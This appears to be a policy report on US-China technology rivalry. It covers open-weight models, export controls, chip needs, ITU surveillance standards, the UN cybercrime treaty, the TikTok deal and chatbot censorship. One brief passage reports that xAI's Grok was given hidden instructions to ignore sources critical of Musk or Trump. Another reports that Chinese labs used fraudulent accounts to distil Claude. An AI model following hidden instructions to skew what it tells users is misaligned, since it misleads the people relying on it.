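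The delay before open models catch up also determines how long a restriction could protect anything. The US government briefly cut foreign users off from Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026. If open models keep lagging by the same amount, anyone will be able to download a model of that general ability at some point between September 2026 and August 2027. So a government that withholds a dangerous capability gains about a year at most. That may be well worth having if defenders use the time to repair their software, but it won't keep the capability from other countries for good.

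### Whether export controls opened China's models

American export controls may have caused the open-weight releases that now undermine American control. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this in policy documents, publications and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted "forks", the copies of a project that developers make to work on. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese language-model project, or about one extra fork for every seven projects, and by 0.012 per American project, or about one for every 83. The difference was greatest around export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards techniques that save computing power.

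Jin and colleagues rightly present this as an association. Forks also measure how much developers use open projects, not why companies release models. The Chinese government has encouraged open collaboration since at least its "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, seven years before the chip controls. Meta gave away its Llama models while it could buy all the chips it could afford, so a company can have purely commercial reasons for doing so.

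Export controls probably did encourage Chinese developers to publish their weights, though, by limiting the number of customers they can serve. A company that is short of chips can't easily host millions of foreign users, but if it publishes the weights, those users can run the model on other chips. Publication also reassures foreign buyers who don't want to send their data to China. The controls seem to have strengthened an existing preference for openness, but nobody has shown by how much.

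### Distillation and limits on foreign access

American developers claim that some of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

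The method is cheap. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the word fragments developers use to price text, 16 million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost $240,000, far less than training a frontier model. But the copier still needs a capable model to train and the chips to train it on, and copying mostly helps a follower catch up rather than overtake.

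Anthropic found the accounts used for distillation because thousands of customers asking similar questions form a pattern. Caixin's commentator therefore seems to go too far in saying that penalties are hopeless because distillation leaves almost no trace. But it is much harder to prove afterwards that a published model learned from particular answers, and harder still to do anything about it once people have downloaded the model.

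The disputes have made closed models harder for foreigners to use. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused service to companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate, including Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. OpenAI requires some business customers to verify their identity, and it hides the full reasoning of its models, partly so that competitors can't train on it. These are commercial decisions by private companies, whereas the June order came from the US government and cut off partner institutions that had done nothing wrong.

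The cut-off was short, but a hospital or a bank can't rely on a service that a foreign government might suspend on a day's notice. The episode gave partners of the United States a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and the best ones available to them are Chinese. American limits on access thus create demand for the models that the pick-sides policy is meant to discourage partners from using.

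### Free models still need chips

An open-weight model is of little use without hardware to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fills about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the model just fits on a server with eight of them. A ministry or a university can afford one such server, and export controls are unlikely to stop it from getting eight chips.

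Serving a whole country is another matter. Suppose the server generates 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day. The following figures are illustrative:

| Use by 10 million people | Tokens per person per day | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional questions | 20,000 | about 460 | about 3,700 |
| AI agents working all day | 1 million | about 23,000 | about 185,000 |

A medium-sized country could buy the first quantity without attracting much attention. The second would be one of the world's larger AI installations, and the country would need the goodwill of American companies and the US government to build it. As people move from asking AI questions to delegating work to it, control over chips will matter more, even if every model is free.

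Scarce computing power therefore restores part of the control that open weights remove. A government that rations chips can limit how many people in another country use AI and how intensively, but it can't stop a small, determined group from using a dangerous model. This makes chip rationing poorly suited to a compact aimed at terrorists, though it would suit one aimed at keeping other countries economically behind.

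Chip rationing also takes effect slowly, because a country keeps the chips it has and developers keep finding ways to run the same model on fewer of them. In the short run, the US government could do more harm by ordering American cloud providers to stop hosting Chinese models, since many users of open-weight models run them on rented machines.

### More choice or two dependencies

A second supplier helps a buyer even if the buyer never uses it. Suppose a country values American AI services at 100 a year and Chinese ones at 70, and the Chinese charge 40. Buying Chinese would leave it with a benefit of 30, so the Americans can't charge more than 70 without losing the sale. Without the Chinese offer, they could charge almost 100. A supplier can also ask for concessions instead of money, such as a vote at the United Nations, the removal of Huawei equipment or a promise not to regulate.

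Most of this advantage disappears once the country commits. If switching to the Chinese system would cost 25 in retraining and new equipment, the country would gain only 5 in the first year by leaving, so the American supplier can raise its price to 95. Rivalry gives third countries the most bargaining power before they sign, which is also when both sides make their most generous promises. Singapore's experience in 2026 fits this pattern, if Caixin's account of the May assurance is right.

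Open weights make it easier to leave a supply alliance. A company can replace one downloaded model with another in days or weeks, and the same American chips will run both. The pick-sides policy makes leaving harder again by penalizing membership in the other group, and whole-package exports also make it harder.

China can also punish a country for siding with the United States. In 2017, the South Korean company Lotte gave up a golf course so that South Korea could place an American missile-defence system there. Within weeks, 87 of Lotte's 99 supermarkets in China had stopped trading, according to the Straits Times column *How Singapore can make its own decisions despite others’ demands* (2026). The column argues that a small state can't end its dependence on the great powers but can prepare early and give them less leverage. In AI, that could mean owning enough chips for essential services,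 keeping tested copies of several models and avoiding long contracts with a single provider.

On balance, third countries have gained a choice of models but very little choice of chips. A Kenyan company can pick among good free models from rival countries, and nobody can take them back, but if it needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, it has one realistic source. Caixin's commentator calls a split in hardware beneath shared software the worst of both worlds, because everyone pays for duplicate chip industries without gaining security. For a country that builds neither chips nor frontier models, that split is still better than a compact that restricted access to both.

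The European Union is one of the few outsiders with something both powers need. Neither can make the most advanced chips without ASML's technology, unless China succeeds in copying it. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, the same month it proposed laws to reduce Europe's technological dependence. The Commission sees no contradiction, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that cooperation will contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty. Tao reports that French critics called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe". According to the Caixin commentary, Europe is handing its leverage to the United States for virtually nothing. The declaration did not oblige the EU to give up any control over ASML, so the EU can still ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to chips and a promise that the June cut-off won't happen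 again.

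## Surveillance standards and the UN cybercrime treaty

Chinese and American companies also both sell cameras and software that recognise faces to third countries, and both countries belong to the international bodies that write technical rules for such products. Neither fact shows that the two powers run surveillance together, because companies can sell similar products without any agreement between their governments, and governments may join the same committee because each wants to write the rules itself. Only a rule that both governments accept would count towards a compact.

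### How a technical standard is made

A technical standard specifies what a product has to do, so that one company's camera, for example, works with another's software. The ITU, a UN agency, writes many of the standards for video surveillance. It has 193 member states and about 900 other members, mostly companies and universities, according to Wouters in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*. Governments and companies can propose a standard. A study group of specialists decides whether to take it on, and members then draft the text, which typically takes about two years. Delegates say companies are doing more of this drafting.

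The ITU has two ways of approving a standard. Its quick procedure is only for standards without policy or regulatory implications (ITU, 2024). Once the study group considers a text ready, members have four weeks to comment, and the standard takes effect if nobody raises a serious objection. If a dispute goes back to the study group, blocking the text takes at least two governments. Under the slower, traditional procedure, the ITU formally consults governments first, and a single government can then block the standard.

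The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies, one for each country, and companies take part through these bodies. A country that joins a committee as a participating member must vote on every draft, while an observer can only comment. The joint ISO/IEC committee on biometrics, the measurement of faces, fingerprints and other bodily features, allows 36 months to develop a standard and revises the draft every six months, according to Garcon (2022). The final draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 countries vote, eight can block a standard that the other 22 support.

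China has one vote in ISO, the same as Luxembourg, so it gains influence mainly by proposing and drafting standards. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) reports that China was a participating member of 732 ISO committees in November 2021, more than any other country. But it ran the secretariats of only 68, compared with 132 for Germany and 98 for the United States. Chinese authorities reportedly pay companies that lead standards work up to a million yuan a year (about $155,000), and critics say these payments reward the number of proposals more than their quality.

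These standards are voluntary. Countries adopt them partly because World Trade Organization rules ask members to base their technical regulations on international standards, and doing so protects a country from complaints that it is obstructing trade. Poorer countries also often lack the experts needed to write standards. In the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, Richard Wingfield of the human rights company Global Partners Digital gave this as the reason African states tend to go along with China and the ITU. A city that copies an ITU standard into its tender for cameras gives an advantage to the companies that wrote it. Companies can also profit from patents on technology that a standard requires, as the Heritage Foundation (2022) points out.

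### The face-recognition draft

The Financial Times report of December 2019 drew on leaked documents about several Chinese proposals at the ITU. The most controversial was *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*, which the ITU registered in 2017. An early contribution to the text, ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2018), came from the state-owned operator China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE, a Beijing university and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It went to a multimedia study group whose chairman worked for Huawei.

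The draft described systems that could compare one face with a library of images, or compare two libraries with each other. Proposed uses included finding suspects, checking hotel guests and tracing the movements of a person who kept appearing at the same places in a shopping centre. Critics objected that the systems could sort people by race and skin colour, and that the text didn't clearly forbid selling the data. The European Commission complained that the draft contained no privacy safeguards and was incompatible with EU law.

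The sponsors had chosen the quick procedure, but European governments argued that face recognition clearly had policy implications. In March 2020 the study group moved the draft to the traditional procedure, under which any one government could stop the standard. It confirmed the change in June, after 14 European states and the EU had asked for it in ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2020).

The study group reached no consensus that summer, as ITU (2020) recorded. China Telecom tried again in December, at a meeting that one of its employees chaired. Twenty EU states, the Commission, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan objected. Wouters writes that the chair seemed to have difficulty accepting the lack of consensus. In ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), 19 European states and the EU proposed ending the work. Britain made a similar proposal, and the study group agreed to stop in April 2021.

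American delegates supported the opposition but did not lead it. In April 2020 they joined Canada and Australia in questioning whether the ITU should set norms in this field, but the United States did not sign the European requests of 2020 and 2021. It later used the same tactic when it joined Britain in ITU's *Request to change the Approval Procedure* (2023), which concerned a standard on civilian drones. American companies played little visible part. They prefer bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, where they are stronger.

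Other ITU standards cover face recognition, even though work on the face-recognition draft ended. *Geopolitics of digital standards* counts 33 proposals with "surveillance" in their titles on the ITU's agenda between 2017 and 2020, all with editors from Chinese organisations. By November 2021 the ITU had approved 15, dropped two and was still working on 16. One that it adopted in 2019 describes searching large amounts of video for a person by face, build or clothing colour. The meeting that ended work on the draft also completed three other video-surveillance standards, according to ITU (2021).

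Similar work has continued since. ITU's *F.743.36* (2025), a standard for recognising vehicles in surveillance video, reached the final comment stage in October 2025 under the quick procedure. It lists public security among its uses, and two of its editors had worked on the face-recognition draft.

Western countries have been less troubled by comparable standards elsewhere. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* summarises a 2019 ISO/IEC standard that gives guidance on building a watchlist of faces and checking people on camera against it. The biometrics committee that produced the standard has an American secretariat. The standard is narrower than the Chinese draft and has much more about accuracy and image quality, but police could use either to find a protester in a crowd. The objections at the ITU were partly about privacy and partly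 about who would write the rule, and Wouters acknowledges that Western dominance in standard-setting was also at stake.

The think tank ITIF argues in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that troubling proposals are isolated and mostly confined to the ITU, and that human rights advocates risk politicising technical work. This is reasonable for a standard on how cameras exchange signals, but less convincing for one that describes how to search for a person, because the people drafting it are already making choices about police powers.

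The same two camps formed over New IP, a Chinese plan for new basic rules for moving data across the internet. At a meeting in December 2020, about 100 Chinese participants supported it, and Burundi spoke in favour on behalf of ten African countries. All the EU states, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan opposed it, and the study group ended the discussion without agreement. China and the United States were competing to write the rules, and neither got a new rule that the other opposed.

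### Who sells surveillance technology

The political scientist Steven Feldstein published an early worldwide index of AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment in 2019. He found that Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 countries, 36 of which had joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. American companies supplied it to 32 countries. The index showed which countries had the technology but gave little idea of how much each had bought.

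In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) extended this work by counting individual deals. They began with the 1,300 references behind Feldstein's index and confirmed that 313 described international sales. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company named there, and of other companies in a list of 2,878 surveillance AI firms. Software picked out possible deals and research assistants checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

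Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies 215. Together that is only 28 percent of the total. For "smart city" systems alone, China came first with 158 deals and Germany second with 124. If the US and Chinese governments agreed to ration surveillance technology, buyers would still have many other suppliers, which is very different from the market for advanced AI chips. (A deal for one building counts the same as a deal for a national network, so shares by value could be quite different.)

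The two countries also have different customers:

| Average number of deals per buying country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| With Chinese companies | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| With American companies | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| With companies from all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Chinese companies had about 26 percent of the surveillance AI deals in the average weak democracy or autocracy, and American companies had about 9 percent. These shares could simply reflect general trade patterns, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with trade between the same countries in other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. China's surveillance exports still went disproportionately to weak democracies and autocracies, while its other advanced exports did not. American surveillance exports did not go disproportionately to either those countries or mature democracies.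 American companies might not disclose sales to unpopular regimes, but comparing China with the rest of the world gave very similar results when the American deals were excluded.

Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. Their purchases had not already been rising before the unrest, and unrest did not have the same effect on their imports of other advanced products, so governments probably bought the systems in response to protests. It is harder to show that the systems then weakened democracy. Political institutions deteriorated around the same time, but a government that is cracking down will probably buy surveillance systems and jail opponents in the same year, even if neither causes the other.

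Beraja and colleagues attribute China's export strength partly to its home market, where the government is a large customer and supplies data for training the software. American companies helped build that market. The Associated Press (2025) found that over 25 years these companies had "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state, selling billions of dollars of technology to the police, other government agencies and surveillance companies. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) describes the reporting, which drew on more than 100 sources and tens of thousands of documents. The police use the system to keep tens of thousands of people they regard as troublemakers from leaving their home province, and some from leaving their homes.

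IBM, Dell and Cisco were among the US companies that supplied China's surveillance network, according to Associated Press' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role*. The companies named in the investigation said they had complied with export law. They may well have, because the export restrictions Washington imposed after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 were narrow. Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows* adds that both Republican and Democratic administrations helped promote sales of servers, cloud services and biometric systems that Chinese police later used.

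In 2019 the US government put eight Chinese technology companies, including the camera maker Dahua, on its trade blacklist, but by then the Chinese industry could export on its own. For most of this history, American companies had supplied that industry, a future competitor, because it was a good customer. Their sales spread surveillance technology more widely, and nothing in the record suggests that the two governments had agreed on who should get it.

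### What the cybercrime convention requires

The UN Convention against Cybercrime comes closer to a rule that both governments accept. According to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*, it requires members to outlaw acts such as hacking and online child abuse, sets standards for collecting and sharing electronic evidence, and creates a 24-hour network of contact points.

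Each member has to give its own authorities the power to make companies preserve data and hand it over, to search computers, and to record who is communicating with whom as it happens. For serious offences, which each country defines for itself, the authorities must also be able to intercept the content of messages. A request for evidence from abroad then works like this:

1. Police in one country ask another country's contact point to have the data preserved before the company deletes it.
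2. Their government sends a formal request for the data.
3. The government that receives the request decides whether to refuse it. It may do so if, for example, the conduct is not a crime under its own law or the request seems designed to punish someone's political opinions.
4. If it agrees, it obtains the data from the company and passes it on.

Under the most disputed provision, members share evidence on request for the offences in the convention and for any other crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not the suspect used a computer to commit it. Such crimes include murder and fraud, as well as insulting the president in a country where that carries five years in prison.

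### From the first vote to the signatures

Russia proposed the UN cybercrime treaty, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start drafting it. China voted in favour and the United States against. The United States already belonged to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, and saw no need for a second one. China had never joined that convention and wanted a treaty it could help write.

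After losing the vote, the United States took part in the negotiations and tried to keep the list of crimes short. China wanted a longer list and proposed adding the spread of false information that could cause serious social disorder, but the final text leaves that offence out. In August 2024, Iran tried to remove a clause that forbids using the treaty to suppress human rights, but lost by 102 votes to 23. The General Assembly adopted the convention that December without a vote, which both the United States and China allowed although neither had got everything it wanted.

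China signed the UN cybercrime treaty at the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. A State Department spokesperson told The Record that the United States "continues to review the treaty". According to the United Nations, 71 states and the EU signed, including close American allies such as Australia.

Countries have been slow to ratify the treaty, the step that makes it binding on them. By March 2026 it had 74 signatories, but only Qatar had ratified it, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Azerbaijan ratified it on 15 April, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Vietnam became the third later that month, according to Việt Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The convention takes effect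 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and countries can sign it until 31 December 2026.

### Police cooperation or repression

Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argue that the convention will help governments pursue critics and minorities across borders. They mainly object that it leaves the safeguards largely to each country's own law. A member with independent courts will require a judge's approval before the police read someone's messages, but a member without them can satisfy the same article with a police chief's approval. The groups also fear that prosecutors will use the hacking provisions to charge security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws.

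Defenders reply that criminals already work across borders while police wait months for evidence. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the convention "a powerful, legally binding instrument" against cybercrime. For a country with few treaties of its own, a contact point staffed at night could determine whether police find a child abuser before the data disappears. Defenders can also point out that the Budapest Convention allows members to share electronic evidence of any crime, with no four-year minimum.

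That comparison is fair to the text of the two treaties, but their memberships differ. The Budapest Convention began among European democracies and invites other countries to join, while the UN convention is open to every state. A broad duty to share evidence is riskier when more of the governments requesting evidence jail their critics. The right to refuse a request helps only if the receiving government is willing to use it. If Belarus asked Vietnam for an exiled journalist's account details, Vietnam would be allowed to refuse. But if the two governments were on good terms, Vietnam might comply, and the journalist might never learn of the request.

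The convention does not limit which countries can buy or build AI or surveillance systems. It would give third countries access to evidence that they now struggle to get, so it does not seem to be a means of excluding them. Its members will meet to review how they are carrying it out, but no inspector will check whether a police force has misused its powers.

The American absence matters more for this treaty than for most because American companies hold so much of the world's email and cloud data. The US government has no duty under the convention to help a member government get messages stored in California, so that government will still have to use an older treaty or ask the company directly. But the member government can order an American company's local office to hand over what it holds on a customer.

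## TikTok and the control of information

Governments also try to influence what people see on social media and what AI systems tell them. The United States and China have made one deal in this area, over who runs TikTok for Americans. TikTok is a short-video app from the Beijing company ByteDance. Its recommendation algorithm, a machine-learning system, picks each user's next video, so whoever controls it can quietly promote or suppress a subject. About 82 million Americans use the app every day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026). In January 2026, after both governments consented, ByteDance handed much of the American service to a joint venture.

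### Two laws that left room for one deal

In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The same month, the Chinese government put export controls on the algorithms behind social media platforms, so ByteDance could no longer sell its algorithm abroad without Beijing's permission. American courts blocked Trump's attempt to restrict the app, and the dispute stalled until Congress passed a law in April 2024.

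That law bars app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless the president finds that a sale meets two conditions. A foreign adversary must no longer control the app, and the American business must have no "operational relationship" with its former owner, including any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then issued five orders delaying enforcement, although the law allows only one extension of up to 90 days.

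The United States could now shut TikTok down if ByteDance didn't sell it, and China could stop ByteDance from selling the app's most important part, its recommendation algorithm. TikTok could keep running in the United States only if both governments accepted a deal.

Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the US and China had reached a basic consensus on TikTok in Madrid in September 2025 (CGTN, 2025). Under it, ByteDance would entrust American user data and content security to another operator and license the algorithm, and the Chinese government would review the export. Internet Governance Project (2025) cites an investor who described a "licensing deal" as Beijing's bottom line. When the sale closed on 22 January 2026, a few months into the trade truce, Trump thanked Xi for "ultimately, approving the Deal".

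### Who runs what

The American firms Oracle and Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX manage the joint venture and hold 15 percent each. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the 2024 law treats a company as foreign-controlled. It is still the largest single shareholder, as Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* reports. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the seven board seats.

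ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses a copy to the venture, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The venture's announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, divides the running of the service as follows:

| Part of the service | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Retraining and testing the American copy of the algorithm | Joint venture |
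| American users' data | Joint venture, in Oracle's US cloud |
| Rules on what users may post | Joint venture |
| Advertising, marketing and online shopping | ByteDance's American subsidiaries |
| Links with TikTok in other countries | ByteDance's American subsidiaries |

Fortune (2026) notes that the TikTok arrangement largely follows Project Texas, a 2023 ByteDance proposal to store American data with Oracle, set up an independent board and let US officials examine the code. The main change since then is the ownership.

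### What retraining can and cannot fix

A recommendation algorithm of this kind estimates how likely a user is to do various things with a video, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose finishing a video has a weight of 1 and sharing it a weight of 10. If a user has a 60 percent chance of finishing a protest video and a 5 percent chance of sharing it, the video scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A cooking video with chances of 80 and 2 percent scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, so the protest video ranks higher. If someone adds a line of code that multiplies the scores of protest videos by 0.9, the protest video's score falls to 0.99 and the cooking video ranks higher.

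Retraining the algorithm on American data would change the probabilities but wouldn't necessarily remove that line, so someone would have to find it. In a letter to the joint venture, Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who opposed the 2024 law, cites a Justice Department estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code. Oracle thought a review would take three years, or about 1.8 million lines a day. Reviewers would also have to tell political demotions from commercial ones and check every update from ByteDance. If ByteDance sent an urgent security patch, the venture would have to choose between installing it without review and leaving users exposed.

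Markey also asked which models the venture would retrain, on what data and by when, and whether ByteDance would keep supervising the code it had licensed. Four months after the sale, the venture had disclosed little about any of this.

### The settlement in late 2026

The Trump administration considers the problem solved. In July the Justice Department concluded that a 2022 ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied, and on 10 August Vought (2026) told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that they could use the app again. China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) presented the change as evidence that the American objection had always been about ownership and geopolitics.

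*Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, interprets the 2022 ban on apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance. The department's lawyers read "owned by" as meaning a controlling stake, much as people call Zuckerberg the owner of Meta though others hold most of the shares. That reading is reasonable, but the opinion takes its facts about security from a letter by the venture's own general counsel, and it relies on the retraining to show that ByteDance no longer develops the app. It also does not address the 2024 law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm, which is the settlement's weakest point because a licence from ByteDance looks very much like such cooperation.

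Two shareholders in TikTok's competitors and a former ByteDance employee are asking a federal appeals court to overturn the president's approval. Their lawyer alleges, in Ballou's *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (2026), that the venture and ByteDance still share software, AI models and staff, and that ByteDance employees still obtain aggregated data on American users. The venture says only that ByteDance staff cannot directly retrieve data from the secured system. Both statements could be true if someone inside the system gives ByteDance summaries of the data. The government replies that the petitioners sued too late and have suffered no injury that a court can remedy. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

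### What each government gained

The TikTok deal gave the United States American majority ownership, domestic data storage and an American operator that decides what users may post. Trump also kept a popular app online. China kept the algorithm in Chinese hands and established that a foreign government can't force its sale without Beijing's approval. Pekingnology's *More details emerge on the TikTok deal in China* stresses that the American venture has only a right to use the algorithm. ByteDance kept TikTok's main sources of income, advertising and shopping. The Chinese government has its own influence in ByteDance, because a firm backed by its internet regulator holds a 1 percent stake and a board seat in the ByteDance unit that owns TikTok's core technology.

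Each side now runs some parts of the service, and the public terms give the two governments no joint say over what Americans watch. Control of the American part has also passed from one set of owners to another. The new owners could add the same line of code to bury a protest, and the 2024 law would not stop them, because it covers only foreign adversaries. Ballou alleges that several investors had donated to Trump's political projects or invested in his businesses. This doesn't show that they have changed what users see, but it gives Americans who feared political manipulation a new reason to want the code open to inspection.

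The settlement fails as a compact on the second question because it takes nothing from outsiders. The platform now has three versions, according to Harvard Law School: Douyin in China, the American TikTok, and TikTok for everyone else. Users in Nairobi still use ByteDance's TikTok. Other governments can regulate it without permission from the United States or China. In May 2025, for example, the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China.

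### Rules for what AI may say

China regulates the output of chatbots before the public can use them. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, which require developers to register, also forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity, and they require outputs to reflect "core socialist values". A technical standard from February 2024 turns this into an exam:

1. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, which include political offences, discrimination and breaches of privacy.
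2. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
3. In a sample of each, the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones.

The permitted questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system and history. To pass, a developer therefore has to teach the model acceptable answers instead of making it refuse all political questions.

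The US federal government makes its demands on AI models through purchasing. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and cited diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that developers should not build in. Contracts must require vendors to pay for removing a model that breaks these terms. Unlike in China, a company can refuse the contract and still sell the same model to the public. But a developer that sells one model to everyone may change it for all customers to keep the government's business, and "neutral" is vague enough for officials to use against answers they dislike.

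Platforms also face informal pressure from officials. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. The US Supreme Court had ruled unanimously in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. That ruling gives an American company grounds to resist if it is willing to sue the government, while Chinese companies have no comparable protection.

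### Measured censorship

The researchers Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics and repeated the experiment 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while the American GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models were also more restrictive than the American ones when questioned in English, so a lack of uncensored Chinese training text cannot fully explain the difference.

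Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI systems, wrote 1,360 prompts on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, and DeepSeek's R1 model refused 85 percent of them. Refusal rates also exclude answers that repeat an official line. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models. CAISI is part of a government that wants buyers to choose American models, but its finding agrees with the independent studies.

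These tests reveal little about American censorship, because American developers have little reason to block questions about Tiananmen Square. They are sensitive about other subjects. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections in 2024. In February 2025 xAI's Grok briefly had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, which xAI blamed on an employee. A fair comparison would give Chinese and American models questions that embarrass each government and each company's owner. The tested models are also old by now, and newer ones may behave differently.

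Users can remove some of the Chinese restrictions from a model they have downloaded. The American company Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, retrained DeepSeek's R1 on 40,000 prompts and published a version that answers questions on those topics. People who use DeepSeek's own app can't retrain its model. Censorship is therefore less reliable in an open-weight model than on a platform like TikTok, though most users will never retrain a model.

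### Internet governance and third countries

The United States and China have no public agreement on what content platforms may carry or AI systems may produce. They have long disagreed about who should govern the internet. China wants governments to do so, mainly through the United Nations, and claims the right to control information within its borders. The United States has favoured giving companies, engineers and campaign groups a role alongside governments.

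The closest joint positions of the United States and China are broad UN resolutions. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. In December 2025 both countries let the General Assembly adopt by consensus a review of internet governance that made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum can't make binding decisions, so neither country gave up much. Two months later the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with China in favour and the United States against.

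Each power also pressures third countries on its own. RightsCon, a large annual conference on human rights and technology, was due to meet in Zambia in May 2026. Rest of World reported in June that it had been cancelled after China pressured the Zambian government. China had leverage because its state lenders are among Zambia's largest creditors.

The United States directs its pressure at regulators. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules discriminate against American companies. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor. Because the United States wants fewer rules for its companies while China wants less criticism of its government, a country could satisfy either one without helping the other.

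The United States has become a weaker opponent of Chinese pressure. In January 2026, Trump announced that the country would leave the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends free expression online. China probably welcomed the decision, but the coalition was one of 66 international bodies that Trump decided to leave that day, which suggests a general dislike of such bodies more than a bargain with Beijing.

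## Satellites, radio spectrum and orbital computing

Whoever runs the network between an AI system and its users can cut those users off. Undersea cables carry nearly all traffic between continents, but ships, aircraft, armies and remote villages rely on satellites. A group of satellites that work as one network is called a constellation. The largest is SpaceX's Starlink, which flies in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up. SpaceX and other companies now plan to put AI data centres in orbit as well. Both the satellites and the data centres need radio frequencies, which the United States and China have claimed under the same rules since Beijing took up China's seat in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1972.

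Ukraine's army depends on Starlink, and SpaceX, which owns the network, can decide who is able to use it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage over part of southern Ukraine during an offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine by blocking unregistered terminals there, which disconnected Russian units that had been using smuggled ones.

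### How a country claims frequencies

Two satellites that use the same frequency over the same place can drown each other out. The ITU prevents this with a procedure that only governments can start, so a company has to find one to file for it:

1. The government sends the ITU the planned orbits, frequencies and number of satellites.
2. It asks other governments whose systems might suffer interference to agree on how to share, which the ITU calls coordination. The date of this request sets the priority. A later applicant may start without full agreement, but has to stop any harmful interference with an earlier system.
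3. The operator has seven years to get one satellite working on the frequencies, as Zhang (2022), in *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems*, explains.
4. The government notifies the ITU of the final details, and the ITU enters them in its master register.
5. The operator launches 10 percent of the constellation within two years of the end of the seven-year period, 50 percent within five and all of it within seven, according to the ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*.

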